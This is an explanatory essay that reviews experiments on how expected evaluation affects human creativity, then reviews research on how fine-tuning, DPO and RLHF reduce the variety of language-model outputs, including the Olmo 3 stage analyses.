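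Shyness may also affect how people respond to expected evaluation. In an experiment by Cheek and Stahl (1986), expecting evaluation made no overall difference to the creativity of people's poems. In a separate analysis, though, shy people who expected evaluation wrote less creative poems than others who expected it. Any one result like this is weak evidence, because a researcher who divides a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group that differs by chance. The common pattern in these results is that the average effect can be close to zero while some people do noticeably worse.

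### Fewer ideas from fewer categories

The results so far are all ratings of finished work, but Zhou, Zhai and colleagues (2019) counted ideas in *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation*. They asked mixed-sex pairs of students in China to list ways of improving their university. The students had 20 minutes to send in ideas through the messaging app WeChat. Half the pairs heard that other participants would evaluate their ideas at the end, and the other half heard that nobody would judge the quality. This manipulated expected evaluation, although Zhou and colleagues call it evaluation apprehension.

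The 80 pairs in the final analysis produced 2,159 ideas, which two coders sorted into 30 categories, such as courses and food. Pairs who expected no evaluation averaged 32.95 ideas in 15.05 categories, compared with 21.03 ideas in 11.65 categories for pairs who expected it. Novelty did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that expected evaluation narrows the range of what people produce. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the students chose a more conservative strategy and avoided unfamiliar categories. But a shorter list usually covers fewer categories, so the students who expected evaluation may have drawn on the same mix of ideas and submitted fewer of them. Suppose a pair has 33 ideas in 15 categories, with one idea in each of eight categories and three or four in each of the other seven. A random 21 of those ideas would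 cover about 12 categories on average, close to the 11.65 that Zhou and colleagues observed.

The novelty scores are inconclusive. Zhou and colleagues sorted the ideas into categories and gave an idea a higher score if fewer ideas in the whole experiment fell into its category. An ingenious plan for the cafeteria and a routine complaint about it therefore received the same score. They concede that this rule may not have been fully suitable. We also don't know whether the missing ideas were good. Students told that nobody will judge quality may submit whatever occurs to them, while students who expect an evaluation may leave out their weakest ideas as well as their strangest.

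The effect also depended on whether the students could see their partner's ideas. Expected evaluation cut the number of ideas per pair from 36.05 to 20.05 when they could not, and from 29.85 to 22.00 when they could. Zhou and colleagues think a visible partner spreads the pressure over two people. Amabile and her co-authors found no such effect among the students who wrote poems side by side, but those students were not working on a shared list.

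Zhou and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which the strength of the threat seemed to matter. Members of four-person groups heard nothing about the others, that one of them was an expert, or that all three were. The groups that heard nothing produced the most ideas, and the groups whose members all thought the other three were experts produced the fewest.

### What happens when the experiments are pooled

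A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments after putting them on a common scale, usually d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations. Two meta-analyses cover expected evaluation as a source of stress. *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, 2010) combined 76 experiments. *The Double-Edged Sword of Stress* (Huang and Yu, 2025) combined 99 experiments from 1965 to 2022, with 8,749 participants, according to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University psychology study finds competitive pressure reduces children's creativity*.

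Neither average is for expected evaluation alone. The larger class is social-evaluative threat, which *The Creative Brain Under Stress*, a review article, describes as a situation in which other people judge, or could judge, some aspect of a person negatively. Huang and Yu include tests and competition in this class as well as expected evaluation. For the class as a whole, the two analyses compare like this:

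| | Byron and colleagues | Huang and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Mild evaluative threat | Creativity rose | Creativity rose slightly, not significantly |
| Strong evaluative threat | Creativity fell | Creativity fell significantly |
| Overall pattern | Curved | Curved, with an average of d = −0.08, not significant |

An average effect of −0.08 is very small. A person under no evaluative threat would score higher on creativity than a person under threat about 52% of the time, compared with 78% for Amabile's poems. Among the kinds of evaluative threat, Huang and Yu found that tests significantly reduced creativity. Expected evaluation alone showed a negative trend and competition a positive one, but neither was significant. Time pressure and physical stress clearly reduced creativity (d = −0.45), which pulled the average for all kinds of stress down to −0.20.

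Part of the value of the later analysis lies in its statistics. One experiment often yields several results, for instance when the experimenter scores both the number and the originality of people's ideas. If a meta-analyst treated these as separate experiments, a single laboratory could dominate the average. Huang and Yu used a three-level model, which in its basic form treats result i from study j as a sum:

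d_ij = μ + u_j + v_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the average effect, u_j is how far study j departs from that average, v_ij is how far result i departs from the rest of study j, and e_ij is chance error from a limited sample. The term u_j accounts for similarity among results from the same study, so the model does not count ten such results as ten independent pieces of evidence.

A nonsignificant result doesn't establish that expected evaluation has no effect. If half the experiments had a true effect of +0.30 and the other half −0.46, the average would be −0.08, even though evaluation had an effect in every experiment. The curve in both analyses suggests a similar mix of effects. In both, strong threat harms creativity, but they differ on whether mild threat helps. The benefit was not significant in the larger, more recent analysis, so it is safer to conclude that mild evaluation does little damage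 than that it improves people's work.

The curve would be worthless if researchers could call an evaluation strong just because ratings fell. Huang and Yu guard against this by counting the elements of threat in an experiment. One element makes a threat mild and three make it severe. Experiments can still be hard to classify. For example, Amabile's students expected to receive an expert verdict on their poems by mail, which sounds unpleasant but is much less so than performing in front of a panel.

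Huang and Yu report that competition notably reduced children's creativity, whereas adolescents and adults appeared to benefit from it. This is consistent with the weaker collages at the Sunday party, but it also means that results from young girls are a poor guide to how adults respond to competition.

### How far the first premise stands

Amabile's experiments show that a brief remark about expert judges can lower the judged creativity of open-ended work, and for young women in a laboratory the drop can be large. With other people, weaker threats or clear instructions, the drop may shrink, disappear or turn into a gain, and the best available estimate of the average effect of evaluative threat is close to zero. The claim that expected evaluation narrows people's creative output is therefore too broad. A more defensible premise would be that strong evaluation often makes people's work less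 creative, though we can't yet predict whose.

The claim that expected evaluation narrows creative work is harder to defend than the claim that it makes the work less creative. The most direct evidence of narrowing is the drop in categories that Zhou and colleagues found, but a shorter list of the same kinds of ideas could have produced most of that drop. To test for narrowing in the sense that matters for language models, an experimenter would need to collect several poems from each student, with and without the expectation of being judged, and measure how much the poems differ from one another as well as how good they are.

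## Why expecting to be judged changes what people make

Amabile's students wrote less creative poems after a remark about judges, but the ratings don't show why. Physiological arousal may have led a student to use the most familiar image. Or she may have lost interest in the poem for its own sake, been too worried to think, kept her stranger ideas to herself, or written what she thought poets like. Psychologists have defended each of these explanations, and more than one can be true of the same student.

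### Evaluation apprehension and its neighbors

In 1969 the psychologist Milton Rosenberg defined evaluation apprehension as an experiment participant's "active, anxiety-toned concern" to win a positive evaluation from the experimenter, or at least to give no grounds for a negative one. Expected evaluation is only the knowledge that one will be judged, and a writer can expect a review without worrying about it. Researchers often use one term for both. For example, Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, call a condition "high evaluation apprehension" only because its participants heard about judges.

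Expected evaluation often comes with other conditions. Being watched means that someone sees the work in progress, whether or not they will judge it. What psychologists call coaction only requires people to do the same kind of task near one another. In a competition, the result depends on how rivals do, so excellent work can still lose. An experimenter can promise a reward to everyone who finishes, without judging their work. In *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi define feedback as information about how a person performed a task, and find that it improves performance on average, though its effects vary widely. Any of these conditions can make people apprehensive, and experiments often combine them. The students who expected judges to rate their "Joy" poems also expected feedback, since they were to receive a copy of the evaluation by mail.

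The presence of other people is especially hard to separate from evaluation. Markus (1978) counts others as merely present only if they offer no chance to imitate or compete, control no rewards and can't evaluate the performer or tell her anything useful. Few experiments meet this standard. *Social Facilitation* (Seitchik, Brown and Harkins, 2016) cites a review of 241 studies, in 96 of which the experimenter sat in the same room as the participant who was supposedly alone. Another reviewer judged only 18 of 313 studies to be good tests of mere presence. Of these, Seitchik and colleagues accept only four experiments on performance, because in the others the experimenter could inspect the results afterwards. In two of the four, Harkins found that working beside someone and expecting evaluation each improved performance on simple tasks.

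### Arousal and the most familiar response

Zajonc explained the effects of other people's presence with a theory of learning from Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence. In this theory the strength of a response, E, is the product of habit, H, which grows with practice, and drive, D, which is the person's general level of arousal:

E = H × D

Suppose a student looking for an image of joy has a habit strength of 3 for sunshine and 1 for a dented trumpet. Drive multiplies habit strength, so doubling her drive from 1 to 2 raises the response strengths to 6 and 2, and the gap between them grows from 2 to 4. If these strengths fluctuate from moment to moment, she now chooses the trumpet less often. The ratio stays at three to one, so the theory works only if her choice depends on the gap rather than the ratio.

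To test this idea, Cottrell, Wack and colleagues (1968), in *Social Facilitation of Dominant Responses by the Presence of an Audience*, first created habits of known strength. They had 45 male students read ten nonsense words aloud, such as "lokanta", each one 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. The students then tried to name words that flashed on a screen. On most trials the word was backwards, dim and visible for a hundredth of a second, so they could only guess. A third of the students did this alone, a third in front of two attentive spectators, and a third with two blindfolded students in the room who were supposedly getting used to the dark.

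Spectators made students guess the most practiced words more often. The straight lines that Cottrell and colleagues fitted to their data imply that, of every 30 guesses, the two words practiced 25 times received about 14 with spectators and 10 without. The two words practiced once received about 2 with spectators and 4 without. If students guessed both words in each pair equally often, the effective number of words was about 8.0 with spectators and 9.4 without. The responses in this experiment did become narrower, although they were guesses at nonsense words, pooled across students.

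The blindfolded bystanders made no reliable difference, which suggested that bystanders affect a performance only if they can observe it. Cottrell went on to argue that worry about being evaluated, not the mere presence of others, raises drive. Amabile and her co-authors consider the blindfold test weak, because people who can't see may not count as an audience. Other evidence suggests that presence matters even without judgment. In *Social Facilitation as a Function of the Mere Presence of Others* (2001), people judging the sizes of squares used their favorite numbers more often when another student was there, even though no number would have impressed that student more than another.

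Zajonc's evidence included cockroaches, which probably don't worry about being judged. The 1969 paper *Social enhancement and impairment of performance in the cockroach* argues that company strengthens dominant responses "whatever they are", and so helps or harms performance depending on the task. According to FORRT's *Social Facilitation*, a teaching text from an open-research network, a 2020 replication only partly supported this, as cockroaches in company were slower at both simple and complex tasks.

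Two experiments from 1968 bring the theory closer to creative work. Henchy and Glass compared people who worked alone, in front of nonexperts, in front of experts, or alone but expecting experts to evaluate them later. People gave somewhat more dominant responses in front of nonexperts than alone, and more still when they expected to be evaluated. Amabile reports that experts in the room had a larger effect than a later evaluation, but Diehl and Stroebe quote Henchy and Glass as calling the two effects "almost identical".

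Matlin and Zajonc had people take a word association test alone or in front of an audience. With an audience, people answered faster and gave more common associations. This is the most direct evidence that the presence of others makes verbal responses less original, but Matlin and Zajonc did not test whether concern about evaluation was responsible. Answering faster could also have contributed, because the first word that comes to mind is often a common one.

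Later work by Harkins suggests that effort may matter more than arousal. He used the Remote Associates Test, in which people see three words, such as "note", "river" and "blood", and look for a fourth that goes with all of them ("bank"). People who expected evaluation solved more of the easy items and fewer of the hard ones. They tried harder, which for most people meant producing close associates of each word. Seitchik and colleagues explain that close associates solve easy items but suppress the weak associations that hard items require.

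Results from the Stroop task are also hard to explain by arousal alone. In this task, people name the color of the ink while ignoring a word that names a different color. The dominant response is to read the word. People who expected evaluation made more errors than others when they had a second or less to answer, but with two seconds they named the color faster than others because they had time to correct themselves. A student with 20 minutes to write a poem also has time to correct herself, but she must first notice that her image of sunshine is a common one. Nobody measured which images were dominant for the students who wrote about joy, so we can't tell whether expected evaluation pushed them toward those images.

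### Interest in the work itself

In Amabile's preferred explanation, a student who notices a strong outside reason for writing comes to see herself as writing for that reason and less for pleasure. She then explores less, as the componential theory predicts.

The best evidence comes from a 1985 experiment in which Amabile changed people's reasons for writing without telling them to expect judges. Seventy-two people who regularly wrote poetry, fiction or drama each wrote a poem called "Snow". One group then ranked seven intrinsic reasons for writing, another ranked seven extrinsic reasons, and a control group ranked none. Everyone then wrote a second poem, "Laughter", and twelve poets later rated the poems on a 40-point scale. The three groups had scored about the same on "Snow", at about 18 or 19. On "Laughter", the intrinsic group averaged 19.88 and the control group 18.78, while the extrinsic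 group fell to 15.74.

Spending five minutes with a list of extrinsic reasons for writing apparently made experienced writers less creative. But the list included impressing one's writing teachers, enjoying public recognition and getting into graduate school, which all involve somebody's judgment, so it may have made the writers apprehensive as well as changing their motivation. The experiment also can't show that expecting to be evaluated affects creativity through motivation, because none of the writers expected to be evaluated.

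For the theory to hold, interest has to fall when people expect to be judged, and that fall has to account for the lower creativity ratings. In both the mirror and poem experiments, Amabile and her co-authors found no significant effect of expected evaluation on reported interest. Students who wrote beside others reported less interest and enjoyment, though the drop in interest just missed significance, and the creativity of their poems did not change. In the 1979 experiment, the women with instructions lost interest but made collages that were rated more creative. Interest and judged creativity therefore don't move together as the theory requires. Self-reports are crude, though, and a student may not notice a small loss of interest.

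In the collage experiment with the mirror, expecting evaluation had clearer effects on other feelings measured by the questionnaires. Women who expected evaluation reported more concern about it, more anxiety and, with marginal significance, more distraction. Those who were more concerned about evaluation also tended to receive lower creativity ratings (r = −0.41). Amabile and her co-authors treat this as some evidence that interest helps creativity, but a woman can be concerned about judges and still enjoy making a collage.

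The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, even for the claim that concern affected creativity. Women who expected evaluation, or thought someone was watching, had higher concern and lower ratings on average. Concern and ratings would be correlated across the experiment even if concern had no effect on anyone's work. If the correlation covers all 40 women, the reported test statistics imply that these differences between conditions would alone produce a correlation of about −0.33. That leaves little sign that, within each condition, the more concerned women made less creative collages.

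Participants who believed they had an audience were more concerned, by a similar amount whether or not the audience was supposed to judge their collages. Amabile and her co-authors still found no clear evidence that evaluation apprehension caused the weak effect of being watched. They suspected it may be impossible to give people a human audience without making them expect to be judged.

### Worry and divided attention

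Worry could make work less creative by using up attention. A student imagining the judges' comments has less attention left for holding two images together and looking for a third. Alternatively, pressure could narrow attention to the most obvious parts of a task. The women who expected evaluation were more anxious and distracted, which fits either explanation.

Other experiments did not find this anxiety. Diehl and Stroebe's participants produced far fewer ideas when they believed judges were listening, but they felt no less at ease. In *Assessment of the existence of the anxiety component in evaluation apprehension*, people with high evaluation apprehension followed a cue about what the experimenter wanted and rated photographs more positively, but they scored no higher on an anxiety scale. The paper attributes their ratings to a wish to present themselves well.

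Eye movements provide a more direct test of attention. In one task, a white square flashes on one side of a screen and people have to look at the other side. If worry about evaluation uses up attention, people who expect to be evaluated should look at the square more often and correct themselves more slowly. According to Seitchik and colleagues, they did look at the square more often, but they corrected themselves faster than others. This is evidence against the idea that worry overloads attention, at least in a task that takes a second or two.

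Some people are anxious about creative thinking in particular. *Investigating links between creativity anxiety, creative performance, and state-level anxiety and effort* (Daker, Viskontas and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among 506 university students, those with more of this anxiety listed fewer uses for a brick. The correlation was only −0.195, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between students, and the more anxious students' ideas were no less original on average. The researchers also asked 137 of the students how anxious they had felt during the task, but the answers didn't explain why the students with more creativity anxiety had fewer ideas. The study concerns a lasting trait, since the researchers didn't vary whether students expected evaluation, but it gives little reason to think that momentary worry makes ideas less original.

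### Ideas people keep to themselves

A person may have an unusual idea and decide not to share it. Brainstorming research is useful for studying this self-censorship because participants are supposed to say everything that comes to mind. Alex Osborn, who popularized brainstorming, claimed that people would think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers tested this by comparing real groups with "nominal" groups, made by pooling the ideas of people who had worked alone and removing duplicates. Real groups did worse in 18 of 22 experiments.

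Brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, possibly because members fear one another's opinions or because only one person can speak at a time. Diehl and Stroebe first tested whether people working alone produce fewer ideas when they expect to be evaluated. They had 36 male psychology students speak their ideas into a microphone for 15 minutes on each of two topics. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating the ideas, others believed that psychology classes would watch a videotape, and the rest heard nothing about an audience. Those who heard nothing about an audience averaged about 47 ideas per topic, compared with about 26 for each of the other groups.

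Diehl and Stroebe found no larger drop on topics where an honest suggestion might offend fellow students, such as reducing the number of foreign workers in West Germany, although they had expected one. They attribute the overall drop to self-censorship, but a count of spoken ideas can't show whether anyone had thought of the 21 missing ideas. Their result also conflicts with an earlier experiment by Maginn and Harris, in which judges behind a mirror made no significant difference.

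Another of their experiments tested whether waiting for a turn could explain the poor results of real groups. Sixty students brainstormed in fours about how to reduce unemployment. Some worked in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was speaking, and in two conditions they could speak only when nobody else was. The average number of different ideas per four people was:

| Condition | Ideas |
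|---|---|
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106.00 |
| Separate rooms, lights they could ignore | 102.67 |
| Separate rooms, waiting their turn, unable to hear the others | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, waiting their turn, able to hear the others | 37.67 |
| Ordinary group | 55.67 |

Having to wait cut output by more than half, even when no other member could hear the ideas and disapprove. Each condition had only three groups of four, but the difference was very large. Low output in brainstorming groups is therefore poor evidence of evaluation apprehension, and the stronger evidence comes from people who worked alone.

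Even experiments that manipulate the audience can be misread. In the older experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, groups produced the fewest ideas when all their members believed the others were experts. These members may have felt inhibited, but Diehl and Stroebe point out that each may also have thought the experts would do well enough without her. However, the members did report feeling inhibited and reluctant to offer ideas.

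### Having ideas and choosing among them

Self-censorship acts on ideas a person has already had, whereas arousal, worry and lost interest could stop ideas from occurring. Suppose a student would normally think of ten images for her poem, two of them strange. If expecting evaluation makes her think of only six of the ten, at random, she still has an 87% chance of thinking of at least one strange image. If she thinks of all ten but refuses to risk a strange one, neither strange image will appear in the poem. Caution in choosing ideas can therefore narrow her work more than having fewer ideas overall.

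A laboratory experiment with 73 people separated producing ideas from selecting and refining them. People who expected outside evaluation while producing ideas produced fewer, while those who expected it during selection and refinement were better at making their ideas appropriate. People who expected evaluation only during the second stage had the most creative results. This may help explain why experiments on finished work disagree, since a student writing a poem produces and selects ideas at the same time.

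Choosing ideas more carefully doesn't always favor originality. In *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) report that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones when picking their best. If expecting to be judged makes people apply that preference more carefully, their work could become more suitable but less original. A single creativity rating would combine both changes.

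### Guessing what the judge likes

A writer who expects to be judged may also write to the judge's taste. She guesses what the judge values, looks for ideas that fit, and revises the poem to match. She can do this without being afraid or losing interest. The people who followed the cue when rating photographs seem to have done something similar.

Diehl and Stroebe use this kind of explanation to account for why individual assessment increased output in their first experiment, while judges reduced it in the next. In the first, boys working alone produced about 84 ideas per four boys when they expected the experimenter to compare their individual output, and about 65 when they expected their ideas to be pooled with others'. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that these boys believed the experimenter wanted many ideas, while the students with judges believed that quality mattered. Another of their experiments,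 in which people worked alone, is consistent with this. Adding judges and a videotape cut output from 102 ideas per four people to 66 when people expected individual assessment, but only from 82 to 78 when they expected their ideas to be pooled.

If people adapt to the standard they imagine, clear standards should help. Speckbacher (2021), in *Does performance evaluation kill creativity?*, concludes from earlier research that evaluation can support creativity when people know what kind is wanted and how it will be measured. The "Joy" poems are hard to explain this way, though, because the poets who rated them were looking for creativity. If the students who expected judges were writing for them, they must have misjudged what such judges value. Perhaps they assumed that poets prefer correct and polished work, but Amabile and her co-authors did not ask them what they thought the judges wanted.

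### If the judge leaves or asks for novelty

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if an experimenter announced halfway through that nobody would judge the work after all, or said at the start that the judges value novelty.

| Explanation | Evaluation lifted halfway | Judge known to like novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Uncommon responses return as the person calms down | No improvement, since the person is still aroused |
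| Lost interest | Slow recovery, or none during the session | Little improvement, since the reason for working is still external |
| Worry | Quick recovery, except in people who are anxious anyway | Better if it feels like permission, worse if it feels like another demand |
| Holding back | Unspoken ideas appear at once, weak ones included | Strange ideas appear, and ordinary ones may stay hidden |
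| Guessing the judge's taste | People return to their own taste or the experimenter's | Work becomes more novel, but perhaps in the same way for everyone |

How quickly people recover once the judging ends would help show whether they were holding ideas back or had lost interest. A student who has been holding back a strange image can write it down as soon as the judges are gone. Lost interest should take longer to return, because in experiments with rewards, surveillance and deadlines, people remained less interested in the activity afterwards.

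On the second change, the closest evidence from Amabile's experiments is that the women given instructions in 1979 did well. But they knew how to satisfy the judges, not just that judges like novelty. A cue to think creatively also helped the students in Daker and colleagues' study. Those anxious about creativity found fewer valid analogies than the others without the cue, but with it they did about as well, after controlling for general anxiety and reasoning ability.

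Harkins came closest to testing whether advice can help people who still expect to be judged. Everyone in his experiment expected evaluation on the Remote Associates Test. He told some people to wait for an answer to come to mind instead of searching for close associates, and they solved more items than people who received no advice. Telling a poet to be original may be less effective, because a poet who doesn't recognize her first image as common has no reason to replace it.

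## Where language models lose variety during training

In all these explanations, a person knows that someone will judge her work. If preference training has a similar effect on a language model, the model should lose most of its variety at that stage. Anyone can check this if the developer releases a copy of the model from each stage of training. Researchers who discussed the problem in 2022 had to guess how OpenAI had trained its models, and they guessed wrong about a well-known example.

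### The mistaken case against RLHF

Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, described odd behavior in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly said that the question had no single answer, and it often gave the next word a probability above 99%. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci, an older base model, spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When Janus changed an answer partway through and let the model continue, it usually returned to almost the same ending.

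The post originally blamed RLHF in its title. Janus had discussed the model with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned that assumption. Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, so human judgment played a part only in choosing examples for the model to imitate.

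Researchers at Conjecture, the AI company where Janus had done this work, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Their post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), reports that this model did not settle on 97. Across four requests for random numbers, the base model's answers did not consistently have higher entropy than the trained models' answers. The researchers wrote that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning does.

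Janus had measured the entropy of the next word, and a commenter objected that this can miss similarities that readers notice. For example, a model may word each sentence in many ways and still end every story with a wedding party. The commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than those of text-davinci-002. Other commenters pointed out that davinci was not the base for either of the newer models, so Janus's comparison had not isolated the effect of fine-tuning.

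Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning and RLHF more directly in 2023. When models summarized texts, their output was less varied after RLHF, both across summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. RLHF can therefore reduce variety beyond what fine-tuning has already removed, but not on every task.

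### One family of models, stage by stage

Later researchers traced the loss to different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that found the steepest drop at DPO for stories, at the reward stage for other creative tasks, and at supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. They suspected that the training data might matter as well as the method, and the Olmo 3 models let them look at both. They tested 13 models of the same size, which share one base model and follow three routes from it:

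- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models.
- The RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable tasks such as math and programming.

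Each model gave 16 answers to every request in 15 sets of tasks, which included summaries, programs, math problems, stories and questions on contested values. Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of the wording, the mean pairwise distance in meaning, the Vendi score, and how far the answers contradicted one another. The table shows the changes in mean pairwise distance as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over all the tasks:

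| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO on both training routes that used them. But the models had less variety left when DPO began. DPO removed about 11% of the remaining variety in the Think models and 37% in the Instruct models. A developer who started from the fine-tuned Instruct model would have good reason to attribute the loss of variety to DPO.

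The two routes lose variety at different stages but end at nearly the same level. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data affect when a model loses variety, but perhaps not how much it has left at the end. They think the Think models narrowed so early because they imitated only two teachers. The Instruct models support this explanation, since fine-tuning on broader data restored about 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also left out the written reasoning and the Instruct models had been through one more round of fine-tuning.

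DPO's effect on variety depended on the task. On a set of school math problems, DPO raised the Instruct models' variety by 21% of the base level, and the reinforcement learning that followed removed 37%. On questions about what a program would output, DPO alone removed 63%. Tasks differ so much that we can't use an average over 15 of them to infer what happens to creative writing in particular.

Reinforcement learning can preserve most of a model's variety. The RL-Zero models kept between 71% and 105% of it, depending on the task. But they weren't rewarded for pleasing a judge, so we can't infer much from them about reinforcement learning on human preferences. They also improved much less, solving 50% to 61% of the school math problems at the first attempt, compared with 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model.

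There are two reasons to be careful about concluding from these results that preference training does not reduce variety. First, the DPO data seem to contain no human ratings. They came from Delta Learning, a method that pairs a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's, and for the Instruct models also from pairs that a GPT model had judged. Human raters who prefer familiar text might have narrowed the models more. Second, the teacher models had been through post-training themselves. GPT-4 had undergone RLHF, so a model that learns from its answers may inherit a loss of variety that preference training caused in GPT-4.

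### Better stories, mostly narrowed before DPO

The results for stories are the most relevant to a comparison with Amabile's poems. Supervised fine-tuning removed 56% of the base model's variety in the Think models and 49% in the Instruct models, while DPO removed a further 6% and 9%. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories, fell by about 62% overall, from 6.9 to 2.6. Most of that drop came from fine-tuning, which lowered the score to 2.9 for Think and 3.2 for Instruct. The mean distance between stories fell by about 63% overall.

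Most of the gain in quality also came early. The judge preferred the fine-tuned versions' stories to the base model's in 93.1% of comparisons for Instruct and 96.8% for Think, and preferred the final versions' stories in over 97%. DPO therefore added little to either the gain in quality or the loss of variety. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety in stories and won only about half of their comparisons, as we would expect if their training had hardly changed how they wrote fiction.

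Only two of the four measures, the mean distance and the Vendi score, fell steeply. Karouzos and colleagues computed both from the same embeddings, so they are not independent evidence that the stories became more alike. The wording became more varied. The measure of contradiction is 0 when the answers all imply one another, 1 when they are unrelated, and higher when they conflict. It fell only from 1.16 to 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, so the trained models still wrote stories in which different things happened. Most likely, these stories have different events but similar themes, settings or tone.

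Some of the base model's variety may also have been worthless. Its stories scored very low for variety of wording, which can happen when a text repeats itself. Sixteen stories that break down in different ways may differ widely in meaning without giving a reader the equivalent of 6.9 good ideas.

### Variety that consisted of mistakes

For tasks with a correct answer, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the variety a model lost by making fewer mistakes from the variety it lost among its correct answers. They measured the mean distance between all of a model's answers, and then between only the correct ones. On geometry problems, for example, the mean distance between all answers fell from 0.198 in the base model to 0.101 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.097. Between correct answers, it fell from 0.145 to 0.087, a drop of 0.058. About 60% of the loss therefore remains when mistakes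 are excluded, and the other 40% came from getting more answers right.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained when only correct answers were compared. The base model's programs varied widely (0.411), but mostly because they failed in different ways. Its correct programs were nearly as uniform (0.123) as the Instruct model's (0.091). However, the base model seldom solved these problems, so the comparison relies mainly on the few it solved more than once, which were probably the easiest.

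Karouzos and colleagues report a figure of 38% for another set of short programming problems. This may instead be the share of lost variety that came from removing mistakes, because their average distances imply that 62% to 65% of the loss remained among correct answers. If so, programming is not the clear exception it seems to be, and on five of the six tasks they analyzed, most of the loss was of correct alternatives.

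Stories have no correct answers, so nobody can divide up their lost variety in this way. The nearest substitute is to count only the stories that a judge finds good enough. Shypula and colleagues did this and found more usable variety after preference training than before it. Their result is compatible with the 62% drop because a base model can write many kinds of stories but few good ones.

### Models that vary more than people do

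A fall from the base model's level is only a problem if the base model had about the right amount of variety to begin with. Skobelev and colleagues use people as the standard instead. They ask how likely it is that two independent answers to the same request will match. If a share pₐ of the answers are of type a, this collision probability is

C = Σ pₐ²

and dividing the model's value by people's gives a collision ratio, R. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that C is 0.5. A model that gives one of the answers 90% of the time has a C of 0.82 and an R of about 1.6. An R above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and an R below 1 means that it varies more than they do.

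Four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, answered questions from three large opinion surveys. Each request described a demographic group, and the researchers compared the answers with those of real people in that group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model was close to 1. The same models then wrote programs, and the researchers compared the structure of these programs with that of human solutions. The programs from both Gemma models varied less than people's, while those from both Qwen models varied more, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

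So post-trained models can be too varied as well as too repetitive. The programming result may exaggerate the excess variety, because the human programs had all passed as correct, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety could therefore come from mistakes.

Skobelev and colleagues also fine-tuned the four models on real survey answers so that they would imitate people directly. After about 3,000 examples, every median ratio was within 10% of the human level. The ratios on programs also moved toward 1, from both above and below. A small amount of fine-tuning could move a ratio further from 1 at first, as when the smaller Qwen model's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it came back down.

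The mathematics explains why imitation has no built-in tendency to narrow. Imagine training many copies of a model, each on a different sample of people's answers. The average difference between the copies' collision probability and people's is

V + Σ bₐ² + 2 Σ pₐbₐ

where bₐ is the copies' average error in estimating how common answer a is, and V is how much their estimates vary from copy to copy. Neither of the first two terms can be negative, so they make the models more repetitive than people. The last term is negative if the models underestimate the most popular answers, and it can outweigh the other two. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are.

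Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the Olmo 3 models' output. The training examples are a likelier cause than the method itself, because they came from other models whose answers already had little variety, and the same method can widen a model's answers when the examples are varied. However, the evidence for that widening comes from survey answers and short programs, which are very different from fiction. Nobody has yet shown that fine-tuning Olmo 3 on stories by many human writers would have kept its stories varied.

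### Losing the ability to take the other side

A poet who always writes about sunshine when left alone may still write well about rain if an editor asks. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) draw a similar distinction in language models between a narrow habit, which they call "default collapse", and the ability to adopt another view on request, which they call "steerability".

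They used questions about everyday decisions in which two reasonable actions express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model to favor one value and another copy to favor the other. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, topics left out of the training. They applied supervised fine-tuning to three models, DPO to one of these and RLHF to another.

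With all three methods, the models soon chose the trained side on their own, and with more training they became worse at choosing the other side when instructed to. For RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this decline larger. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it chose the trained side regardless of which side the instruction described.

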